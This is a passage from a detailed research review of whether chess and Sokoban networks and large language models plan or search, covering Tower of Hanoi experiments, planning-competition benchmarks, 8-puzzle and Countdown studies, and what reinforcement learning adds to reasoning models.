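A search program needs a way to represent states, a transition model that gives the result of each action, a rule for choosing what to explore next, and an evaluation of what it finds. The studies of Leela and the Sokoban agent have found parts of this list:

| Component | Leela's network | Sokoban agent |
|---|---|---|
| States | Partly found: information about future moves, but no complete future boards | Partly found: future routes, but no complete future boards |
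| Transition model | Partly found: attention heads that follow how pieces move | Partly found: weights that move a route on by one square and stop it at obstacles |
| Choice of what to explore | Not found | Partly found: routes grow from boxes and targets, but many grow at once |
| Evaluation | Partly found: two lines can affect one choice, but no score for each | Partly found: obstacles erase routes and stronger routes suppress weaker ones |

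Ruoss and colleagues did not look for these components inside their network, so all four remain open there.

Leela's network clearly looks ahead in some positions, but the evidence that it searches is incomplete. The Sokoban agent comes closer to search. It generates competing routes, discards those that fail and settles on one, which is explicit search if competition between routes counts as evaluating them. The 2024 study uses a stricter definition, under which a search must predict the value of each plan and pick the highest, and it is doubtful that the agent does this.

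### What carries over to language models

These networks show that a network trained only to choose its next output can look ahead. Leela's network learned to predict which moves a search program would favour, and it developed look-ahead that nobody had designed.

Jenner and colleagues say that their results allow no immediate conclusions about whether language models also look ahead. Leela trained on the results of searches, which ordinary text rarely contains. Both game networks also specialise in one game and receive the whole board at once. Each square has a fixed place in the network, which gives the network an obvious place to store a future move or a route. A language model has to reconstruct the situation from text and share its capacity among many other tasks. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, one of OpenAI's older language models, solved 66.5% of Ruoss and colleagues' chess puzzles from written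 records of the moves, but that score doesn't show whether it looked ahead.

Leela's overridden solutions suggest that look-ahead inside a language model may not control its answer, and that a wrong answer doesn't prove the model never found the right one. Sandmann and colleagues point to similar cases in which a language model's prompt included false examples. Researchers could read the correct answer at a middle layer, but later layers replaced it.

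## Tower of Hanoi: a dispute over what a failed plan proves

Leela's network sometimes found the right move but played another. Failures in written plans are also hard to interpret, because a model can fail by lacking a method, making a mistake somewhere in a long answer, or stopping before the end. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple published in June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size and concluded that the models' reasoning breaks down beyond a certain complexity. The paper started an unusually public argument over which of these kinds of failure had occurred.

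### Four puzzles of adjustable size

In the Tower of Hanoi, N disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, never puts a larger disk on a smaller one, and has to transfer the whole stack to the third peg. The standard method is to move the top N − 1 disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the others back on top of it. If M(N) is the number of moves, then

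M(N) = 2 × M(N − 1) + 1 = 2ᴺ − 1

Eight disks need 255 moves and ten need 1,023.

The second puzzle was a block-stacking task like those in PlanBench. In the third, checker jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In the fourth, river crossing, n actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

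Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without written reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with its standard counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator carried out the moves and accepted any legal plan that reached the goal, even if it was longer than necessary.

On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on large ones. With reasoning, Claude solved nearly every five-disk tower and almost no eight-disk ones. The written reasoning grew longer as the puzzles got harder, but became shorter near the point where accuracy collapsed, even though the models had plenty of tokens left.

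The researchers then put a solution method in the prompt, and accuracy barely changed. They found this especially significant because following a method should be easier than devising one. That reasoning is fair for the Tower of Hanoi, where the method determines every move. For checker jumping, however, the supplied algorithm was only to try moves and backtrack, so the model still had to do the search itself.

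In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, took the paper as confirmation that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training data. He conceded that many people also fail with eight disks, but replied that we build computers to solve long, tedious problems reliably. Kambhampati was milder, and told Marcus that models could still be useful without reliably learning any single algorithm.

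### How errors compound

Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of a flawless run is

0.999²⁵⁵ ≈ 77% for eight disks, and 0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 36% for ten

With twelve disks (4,095 moves), the chance of finishing without an error falls below 2%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has made this argument about accumulating errors against all models that write one token at a time. It would apply to any long plan, but it assumes that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them.

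Apple's results don't fit a constant, independent risk of error on each move. On ten-disk puzzles the first wrong move typically came after about 100 moves, which suggests an error rate near 1% per move. At that rate Claude should have solved only 73% of five-disk puzzles, yet it was almost perfect on them. It also sometimes failed before move 50 on twelve-disk puzzles, even though it got past move 100 on ten-disk ones.

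Errors can also cluster. A model that makes no errors in half its attempts and many in the rest will solve half its puzzles at any length, whatever its average error rate. One error can also make the next more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found this effect in standard models, and found that deleting the earlier text reduced it. Reasoning models did not show the effect.

Correction makes an even bigger difference. If a check catches 99 of every 100 slips, the 99.9% model's chance of completing ten disks rises from 36% to 99%. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this much further with 20 disks, which need 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to separate model calls and kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree (the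 worst case), the vote is right with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

For p = 0.99 and k = 4, the vote picks a wrong move about once in 100 million moves, so the chance of a flawless run is 99%. Their system completed the puzzle without an error. The researchers had already divided the task into single moves, so the result is evidence that the system can carry out a plan, but not that it can find one.

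### The first published reply

Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiments. Lawsen credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. The comment raises three main objections, which vary widely in quality.

The weakest objection concerns output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a twelve-disk solution takes roughly 41,000 tokens and a thirteen-disk one 82,000, while Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000. They therefore could not write out the thirteen-disk solution, but most models had collapsed before nine disks. An earlier version of the comment put the limit at six or seven disks because it assumed that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step. After readers pointed out that they don't, Lawsen argued that models stop early by choice, citing an output circulating online in which a model stopped "to avoid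 making this too long".

The objection about river crossing is correct. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and Apple had counted these impossible cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases from the revised paper, but pointed out that most of the drop in accuracy had already happened at three pairs. The three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings, and Claude typically went wrong by the fourth. Neither output limits nor a small chance of error at each move can explain such an early failure in such a short plan, so it is better evidence of a planning problem than any of the Tower of Hanoi results.

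Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" but gives no figure, and acknowledges running too few trials for firm statistics. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have recalled it. Still, writing it shows that a model can produce a method that works for any number of disks, which a correct list of the 255 moves for eight disks would not show.

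Shojaee and colleagues replied that tools can hide a lack of understanding, as when a student lets software do an integral. That is reasonable if the question is whether a model can carry out the steps itself, but the program is relevant evidence of whether the model has a plan. Tools also matter for newer models. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) excluded puzzles whose solutions would not fit in a model's output, and GPT-5's overall accuracy across the 44 kinds of task still fell by about 17% without tools.

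### Random sampling and solvable rivers

Another suggestion was that the models failed because software picks each token partly at random, so a long answer will eventually include a poorly chosen one. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, a setting that always takes the most likely token. The model solved none of the eight-disk puzzles at this setting. Under ordinary sampling, it solved 18.2% of them and did not collapse until nine disks. On a block-stacking puzzle with four blocks, it scored zero at temperature zero and 44.1% under ordinary sampling.

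Random draws are therefore not the main cause. Accumulated slips could still explain the failures, because a model's most likely token can be wrong, and at temperature zero the model will make the same mistake every time.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each setting. To get around the output limit, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time. The model still failed consistently at around eight disks. Two copies taking turns to propose moves began to struggle at four disks, often going back and forth through legal moves without making progress. Output length therefore wasn't the whole problem. However, errors could still accumulate across the stages, and the model had to work out at each new prompt how far the plan had got.

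The river-crossing tests used only solvable cases. Gemini reliably moved 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat that holds three.

This makes sense because, with a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, again and again, without separating anyone from their agent. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings but almost no search. A boat for three forces the solver to split pairs up, and few sequences are safe. The number of moves is a poor measure of how much planning a puzzle requires. The same is true of the Tower of Hanoi, where a short procedure determines every move.

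### Finding a method, carrying it out and keeping going

A single score on the Tower of Hanoi mixes three abilities. The first is finding a method, which the models seem to have done with little trouble. They could write the program, and giving them the method didn't help, as one would expect if they already knew it. Because the method is so familiar, they probably retrieved it as a template, so their success is little evidence of whether they can search for a plan.

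Solving the puzzle also requires carrying out the method without a slip. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested this separately in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* by giving models a rule for choosing which disk to move. The model writes the move number in binary, and the position of the last 1, counted from the right, identifies the disk. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. The researchers also shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would fail. The accuracy of two Gemini models and DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed as the number of requested moves increased.

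They attribute this to small inaccuracies in the network's attention, which add up until they push the model to a wrong token. In the simplest version of their formula, with c moves and a noise level r,

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 ÷ (r × c²))

If r is 0.00003, accuracy is nearly 100% at 31 moves, 87% at 127, 40% at 255 and 3% at 1,023. Independent errors that gave the same 40% at 255 moves would have reduced accuracy to 89% at 31. A steady build-up of noise can therefore cause an abrupt collapse in accuracy without reasoning suddenly failing at any point. The full formula fits most of the tests well, although a good fit doesn't prove that attention is the cause. The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition.

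A model can slip by choosing a wrong move or by losing track of the disks. *LEAD* (2026) describes a test that separates these two errors by supplying the best strategy and asking for each move and the resulting arrangement.

The third ability is keeping going. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, used language models to find attempts in which the written reasoning said that the full answer would be too long. They counted failures of this kind as giving up:

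| Model | Solved, 8 disks | Solved, 10 disks | Share of failures from giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 8% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29% | 5% | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 34% | 7% | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 61% | 22% | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | 16% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22% | 3% | 5.1% |

Lawsen was therefore right about two of these models, including the main one in Apple's paper. But giving up explains few of the failures of Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini almost never gave up, yet it had the lowest scores.

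The exact figures are doubtful. The automatic labels agreed only moderately with human ones, and several percentages are impossible with the 30 puzzles per size that the paper describes. Giving up was also justified in some cases. By the paper's estimate, a Claude model needs 25 tokens per move in the required format, so twelve disks would take about 102,000 tokens, which is more than the limit of 64,000.

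Igbinedion and colleagues also trained a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on successful reasoning that contained no complaints about length. In a version that trained only on even numbers of disks, the model became more persistent on seven-disk puzzles but still rarely carried out the plan correctly. Signs of giving up fell from 0.63 to 0.34 on their scale, while accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%.

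### The same puzzles in 2026

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models without tools on nine kinds of puzzle. They reported results by difficulty level rather than number of disks, so the results don't show whether any model got past the eight-disk barrier. All six models solved the first two levels of the Tower of Hanoi. At the fourth, all but Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 failed completely.

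GPT-5 Pro was among the models that failed on the Tower of Hanoi, but it had the best overall record, solving about 80% of all puzzles. It kept solving checker jumping at higher difficulty than any other model, and only it and Gemini 3 Pro stayed reliable on river crossing as the difficulty rose. These two puzzles require a solver to work out more than the Tower of Hanoi does, so progress on them is better evidence about planning than failure to carry out a long, well-known procedure.

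There seem to be no published results on these puzzles for GPT-6 or Claude Fable. But reasoning models have since written valid plans of hundreds of steps for competition problems, so the collapse Apple found at around eight disks was not a general limit on plan length.

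## Planning-competition problems: reasoning models against specialised planners

In March 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* that language models "fail to plan reliably", and that written reasoning had not fixed this. Eight months later, the same researchers reported that GPT-5 had matched a strong planning program. When they revised their study in 2026 to include newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat every planning program in the comparison.

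### Eight domains and 360 new problems

The first version of *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with 45 newly generated problems in each. A domain is a type of problem with its own actions and rules. The domains are public, but the models are very unlikely to have seen these particular problems. Some problems are trivial and others are huge, with up to 78 Sokoban boxes or 470 lift passengers.

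Each model had one attempt per problem. The prompt contained the PDDL description, a checklist of common mistakes, and a solved example from each of two other domains. The models could not run code or use other tools. VAL checked every plan. The planning programs had 30 minutes per problem. LAMA, a well-established planner, ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and stopped at the first plan it found.

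| System | Problems solved, out of 360 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 |
| LAMA | 204 |
| GPT-5 | 205 |
| Best planning program | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 |

The scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 come from the first version. GPT-5, a reasoning model, was released less than four months after GPT-4.1, a standard model. The two differ in other ways too, but a tenfold jump in so short a time suggests that most of the improvement came from training models to reason.

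### Where the models gained and lost

GPT-5 and LAMA had almost the same total but solved different problems. The table gives the number solved out of 45 in each domain, with the results for disguised names in separate columns:

| Domain | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stack blocks) | 28 | 21 | 12 | 21 | 28 |
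| Childsnack (make and serve sandwiches) | 18 | 38 | 33 | 38 | 25 |
| Floortile (robots paint a floor) | 10 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Miconic (run a lift) | 45 | 35 | 28 | 23 | 9 |
| Rovers (coordinate planetary rovers) | 34 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Sokoban (push boxes) | 21 | 15 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Spanner (collect spanners, tighten nuts) | 15 | 45 | 38 | 30 | 39 |
| Transport (deliver packages) | 33 | 27 | 21 | 22 | 27 |

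GPT-5 solved 50 more problems than LAMA in Childsnack and Spanner combined, and 49 fewer across five other domains. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way path to a gate, picking up spanners along the way, and each spanner can tighten only one nut. LAMA's scoring rule largely ignores the facts that an action makes false, so it scores plans as if one spanner could tighten every nut, and the worker reaches the gate with too few. Anyone who understands the rules can avoid this by picking up every spanner on the way. GPT-5 solved all 45 Spanner problems, including some with hundreds of spanners, but this routine needs hardly any search.

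The models were weak at Rovers and Sokoban, probably for different reasons. In Rovers, a solver has to keep track of up to 29 vehicles as they gather samples, take images and send back data, and LAMA's longest plan has 1,194 steps. In Sokoban, a solver has to look ahead because a single wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The models also wrote several valid plans of more than 500 steps. Apple's ten-disk results suggested an error rate of about 1% per step, and at that rate a plan that long would almost never be free of errors. The newer models must either make far fewer errors or catch them before they write the final plan.

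### Disguised names again

Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name in the problems with a random string. LAMA again solved 204 problems, but GPT-5's score fell from 205 to 152 and DeepSeek-R1's from 157 to 93, so both still relied on the names. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 245 to 231, close to the best planning program's 234. Gemini's drop was far smaller than o1-preview's on PlanBench's tiny puzzles.

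Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on the disguised version in four domains, including Blocksworld, where it solved 28 problems instead of 21. Renaming can't make a problem easier. Chance may explain part of the gain, since the model had only one attempt at each problem. But it also wrote much longer reasoning when the names were meaningless, so it may have reasoned too little about the familiar versions. If so, the gap between the two scores depends on how much a model reasons about each version as well as how much it relies on names.

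Disguising a domain doesn't always work either. Gemini recognised four of the eight domains from their rules alone and could then have used any routine it knew for them, so a good score on those four is not evidence against recall. But Gemini's performance also held up on the four domains it did not recognise, which is the hardest result in the study to explain as approximate retrieval. It could still have applied a very general routine, such as achieving one goal at a time, and we can't tell from the scores alone what its long written reasoning contributed.

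### What a high score leaves out

These results overturn the claim that language models can't produce correct plans by themselves, at least for classical planning. They also contradict Corrêa and colleagues' own earlier, more specific claim that reasoning models can't compete with planning programs. But all the problems were classical, with no hidden information or failed actions, and any valid plan counted, however inefficient.

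The models' plans are still not guaranteed to be correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 problems, and a user without a checker such as VAL might not have known which ones.

The reasoning models also need far more memory and money than LAMA. DeepSeek-R1 needs an estimated 1,000 GiB or more of memory on specialised chips, over 120 times what LAMA had. The GPT-5 experiments cost about $100, or at most 28 cents per problem. That is less than o1-preview cost for each tiny block puzzle, but LAMA can run on an ordinary computer for almost nothing.

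It often makes more sense to combine language models with planners. In their March 2025 paper, Corrêa and colleagues had a language model write scoring rules in Python to guide a planner's search. Because the planner still did the searching, every plan it found was correct. A model can also translate a plain-language request into PDDL and leave the search to a planner. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 now do this almost without fail on most classical problems. They were weaker on PDDL 2.1, an extension that adds durations and quantities, where their translations usually passed the operational checks but often differed in structure from the reference versions.

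*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a planner improves results on four sets of PlanBench problems. When GPT-5.4 wrote the plans itself, it solved 33.3% of the Mystery Blocksworld puzzles and 7.3% of a disguised set of delivery problems. When it wrote the PDDL and a planner did the search, it solved every problem in both sets. Gemini 3 Flash did no better with the planner, because it already solved about 97% of each set alone.

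GPT-5.4 averaged only about 28% across the four sets without a planner, which is odd because the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%. Users can turn GPT-5.4's written reasoning down or off, and a low setting is a likely explanation. A language model also graded the answers against a reference solution, so it may have rejected some valid alternatives.

### The smaller questions inside a plan

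While it searches, a planning program constantly answers smaller questions, such as which actions are possible now. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench Hard*, put eight kinds of question like this to 15 models. They asked 1,040 questions from 13 domains, and the models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. These are the scores of three of the stronger models:

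| Task | GPT-4o | o1-preview | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every action that is possible now | 25% | 44% | 0% |
| State everything an action changes | 78% | 89% | 79% |
| Find the first impossible action in a plan | 62% | 26% | 70% |
| Remove unnecessary actions from a plan | 54% | 46% | 5% |
| Name a fact that can never become true | 32% | 66% | 68% |
| Name an action that can never become possible | 1% | 12% | 13% |
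| Name a fact that every plan must make true on the way | 29% | 56% | 49% |
| Choose an action that begins a shortest plan | 55% | 80% | 78% |

Kokel and colleagues concluded that even the best models have a very long way to go before they can plan reliably. The conclusion is too strong for today's models. The newest one they tested was OpenAI's GPT-OSS, from 2025, and they limited answers to 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for GPT-OSS. A reasoning model can easily use that up before it answers. This may be why GPT-OSS 120B never listed the possible actions correctly and DeepSeek-R1 managed it only 5% of the time. (The renaming experiment by Debnath and colleagues also had a low limit, 2,048 tokens.)

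The scoring also gave no partial credit, so an answer that left out one of ten possible actions counted as entirely wrong. Partial credit would have raised o1-preview's score from 44% to 57%. When o1-preview misidentified the first impossible action, it was usually off by one position.

The last row is the closest these studies come to testing optimal planning, which means finding a shortest or cheapest plan. Let h*(s) be the length of the shortest plan from state s. An action that leads from s to t is correct if

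h*(s) − h*(t) = 1

A model can be quite good at picking the next step and still rarely find a shortest plan. A solver that always chose correctly would find one, but with 80% accuracy per choice, and assuming independent errors, o1-preview would find a shortest ten-step plan only about 11% of the time.

### Two abilities or one?

The uneven scores on these questions could mean that some are just harder than others, or that planning depends on several distinct abilities. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested these explanations with a statistical method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer depends on one ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

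P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. A version with two abilities that a question requires together multiplies two such terms:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Under this formula, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If the terms are 0.95 and 0.10, the chance of a correct answer is 9.5%. This version balanced fit and simplicity best, ahead of versions with a single ability or with two abilities that could compensate for each other.

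Huang and colleagues distinguished two abilities. Operational reasoning, which covers what is possible now and what an action changes, improved with larger models and with written reasoning. Structural enumeration, which covers what could ever happen and what must happen on the way to the goal, barely improved. With written reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B found the first impossible action in a plan 93.1% of the time, but named an action that would never become possible only 6.9% of the time.

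Some of their experiments support this interpretation. Giving Qwen a complete and correct list of what could be reached raised its score on questions about unreachable facts from 56.9% to 70.0%, but an incomplete list made it do worse than no list. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, its score fell to 35.4%, mainly because the programs described the problem incorrectly. When a program did produce the right list, the model always answered correctly, which suggests it was much better at using the results of a search than at setting one up.

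The models also did far better when they only had to judge suggested answers. On questions about actions that can never become possible, accuracy rose from about 3% to 63% when the format was yes-or-no. The gain is weaker evidence than it looks, since guessing would score around 50%.

The largest models in the study had 27 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues accept that the pattern might change in much larger ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved problems with enormous numbers of possible states, which suggests that they either have more of this second ability or rarely need it. In Spanner, for instance, a model can succeed by picking up every spanner, without listing the unreachable facts. The ability matters more when a problem has no solution, because proving that requires ruling out every route. o1-preview was poor at this, and the competition scores do not measure it.

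### The 8-puzzle

In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tested two of the models from the competition study on a much smaller problem, the 8-puzzle. It has eight numbered tiles and one gap in a 3×3 grid, and each move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap. None of the 181,440 solvable arrangements needs more than 31 moves, and a search program can solve any of them almost instantly.

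GPT-5 solved at most 30% of 50 instances of the 8-puzzle, and only when the prompt demonstrated a simple search method. With just the rules, it solved about 8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro never solved more than one. The same models had solved 57% and 43% of the competition problems, respectively. This gap probably arises because many competition problems let a solver complete one goal at a time. In the 8-puzzle, moving a tile into place often disturbs tiles that are already correct, so search is hard to avoid even though the puzzle is small.

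GPT-5 did better with more attempts. It solved 68% of the problems when it was allowed to continue from its last legal position up to three times and was told what had gone wrong and how long the shortest solution was. The successful runs took 24 minutes and about 75,000 tokens on average, and used 49 moves where 21 would have been enough.

In a final experiment, Schepanowski and Ling gave the models a list of legal moves and asked for one move at a time. No model solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5 returned to an earlier position every time, which ended the attempt. The researchers inferred that the models couldn't plan even when they didn't have to work out which moves were legal.

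But the set-up also removed the models' memory of their own plans. Each request showed only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, so a model could begin a plan in one request and undo it in a later one. GPT-5 had solved 15 of the 50 puzzles when it wrote out the whole solution, so its score of zero in this set-up can't be a fair measure of its planning. That score does show that GPT-5 didn't reliably choose the best move, since a solver that did would get closer to the goal with each move, even without memory.

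### Sokoban corridors

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the target at the other and one box in between. The only sensible plan is to keep moving in one direction. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS 120B did reasonably well in short corridors, but their accuracy fell once the solution needed more than about 25 moves. In the longest corridors, of up to 100 squares, they almost always failed.

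Monti and colleagues suggest that this reflects a fundamental limit on planning ahead, but their own analysis points to counting. An answer had to contain exactly the right number of moves, so the models had to count a long row of identical characters. Small counting errors would build up over a long corridor, as small errors do in the Tower of Hanoi. The models also often repeated themselves until they reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

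A second experiment supports the counting explanation. GPT-5-mini could describe the corridor in PDDL and have a planner solve it, but this helped only modestly. Its PDDL had syntax errors in only 7 of 320 runs. More often, it gave the corridor the wrong length, so the planner's solution was correct for that description but not for the original puzzle. A model can make this error even if it has no trouble choosing actions. In the competition problems, where the PDDL named every location, reasoning models wrote valid plans that were many times longer.

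Ordinary Sokoban is a better test of planning. Monti and colleagues cite a success rate of about 10% to 12% for o1-preview, and GPT-5 later solved 15 of the 45 competition levels, or 33%. The two results come from different levels, so they give only a rough idea of the improvement.

### Extra rules, travel plans and missing tests

Real planning requests are rarely as tidy as competition problems. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) added a one-sentence rule to each of 200 simple problems. One rule required any move of the red block to be followed immediately by a move of the yellow block. Such rules roughly halved the performance of four reasoning models available at the time, and having the models translate the problems into a formal language for a solver didn't prevent the drop. The models evidently adapted poorly to the new rules,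 as they would if they had been following memorised routines that ignored those rules. But the drop doesn't prove that they were, because extra rules can make a problem harder for any solver.

Results on travel planning are more mixed. In the study by La Malfa and colleagues, models had to arrange visits to several cities for a set number of days using only direct flights. Gemini 3 Flash solved 98.4% of these problems and GPT-5.4 only 5.3%. The two were much closer on scheduling meetings with friends around a city (84.4% and 85.3%) and on finding a free slot in several calendars (93.0% and 82.9%). The gap on trips probably reflects settings or grading more than planning ability. La Malfa and colleagues point out that these tasks mostly involve satisfying several conditions at once, not working out a long sequence of actions.

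The competition study includes no Claude model, and nobody seems to have published comparable scores for GPT-6 or Claude Fable. There also seem to be no comparable tests of how well the strongest models find the shortest plan, or plan when actions have uncertain effects.

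## Mazes and number puzzles: whether the written reasoning does the planning

The reasoning models' scores on competition problems don't show how the written reasoning helped. A model might search in the text, or it might work out the answer internally and write text that only resembles a search. To find out which, researchers have used small puzzles whose written steps a program can check, and have altered the text to see whether the answer changes.

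### Search in plain text

In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target, using each number no more than once. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Countdown using DeepSeek's method. When they asked it to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, it made five attempts:

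| Attempt | Result the model wrote | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 − 14 − 20 | −10 | 6 |
| 40 − 14 + 20 | 46 | 46 |
| 40 + 14 − 20 | 34 | 34 |
| 40 + 14 + 20 | 74 | 74 |
| 40 × 14 ÷ 20 | 28 | 28 |

After each attempt, the model wrote whether it had reached 28, so the written reasoning is an explicit search. The arithmetic error in the first line made no difference, because neither −10 nor 6 is the target.

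The model also does seem to compare its results with the target number. Lee and colleagues found that 33 of the model's 576 attention heads attended to the target number when it reached a correct result. Switching off as few as three of them stopped the model from identifying correct results as correct.

A solver can also work backward from the target. To make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, it might factor 32 as 4 × 8 and set the subgoal of making 8 from the other three numbers (30 − 25 + 3). If that failed, it could back up and try another route, such as making 35 and subtracting 3.

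### Why some models learned to search

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two models of similar size the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started with low scores, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B only about 30%. The researchers counted four habits in the models' text: checking results, backing up from a failed approach, setting subgoals and working backward from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama even before training.

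Reinforcement learning can't strengthen a habit that never appears in a successful attempt. To see whether this had held Llama back, Gandhi and colleagues first trained it on examples of the habits written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama then matched or outperformed Qwen. Examples that displayed the habits but ended in wrong answers worked equally well. Examples filled with meaningless placeholder tokens left Llama at about 30% to 35%, so longer outputs alone were not enough.

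When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backing up but weakened the two more goal-directed ones. Trial and error was apparently enough for Countdown. The counts are rough because another language model identified the habits from their wording, and this method can easily miss checking that isn't put into words. Late in training, for example, Qwen stopped commenting on its results and tried one combination after another until it found the answer.

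### What reinforcement learning adds

Llama's improvement suggests that reinforcement learning amplifies what a model can already do. One way to test this is to give the model many attempts at each problem, before and after training. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning often helped only when the model was allowed few attempts. With many attempts, the original model often did better. Training had made good solutions more likely but did not seem to have made new ones possible.

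*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that a problem the model never solves provides no successful reasoning to reinforce. Under DeepSeek's formula, if all 16 attempts fail and have the same format, they earn the same reward, so none has an advantage over the others.

Later work found exceptions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the overall score hid these gains because other problems stopped being solvable. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 reasoning-associated internal features that started close to zero and grew during training.

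*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how amplification could produce a new ability. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it will succeed in about 0.1% of attempts. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it will succeed in about 35%, even though it has learned no new step.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked whether training creates reasoning habits or teaches a model when to use them. They sorted reasoning models' sentences into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result. For each kind, they found a change to the original model's internal activity that made it write such sentences. The original model then solved mathematics problems while signals from the reasoning model determined when to apply each change.

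For four models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76% of the gap between the original model and the reasoning model while changing only 5% to 12% of tokens. For four models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs, it recovered 11%. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use habits it already has, whereas imitation teaches it new ones. The 76% may be somewhat too high, because they had tuned the changes to reproduce the reasoning model's next tokens. But Lee and colleagues also found that, before any reinforcement learning, their model already had parts for checking answers.

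So the training seems mostly to make existing abilities reliable, though it also adds some new ones. Reliability may matter most for planning, because a model that checks its work only occasionally is of little use on a plan with hundreds of steps.

### Mazes with mismatched reasoning

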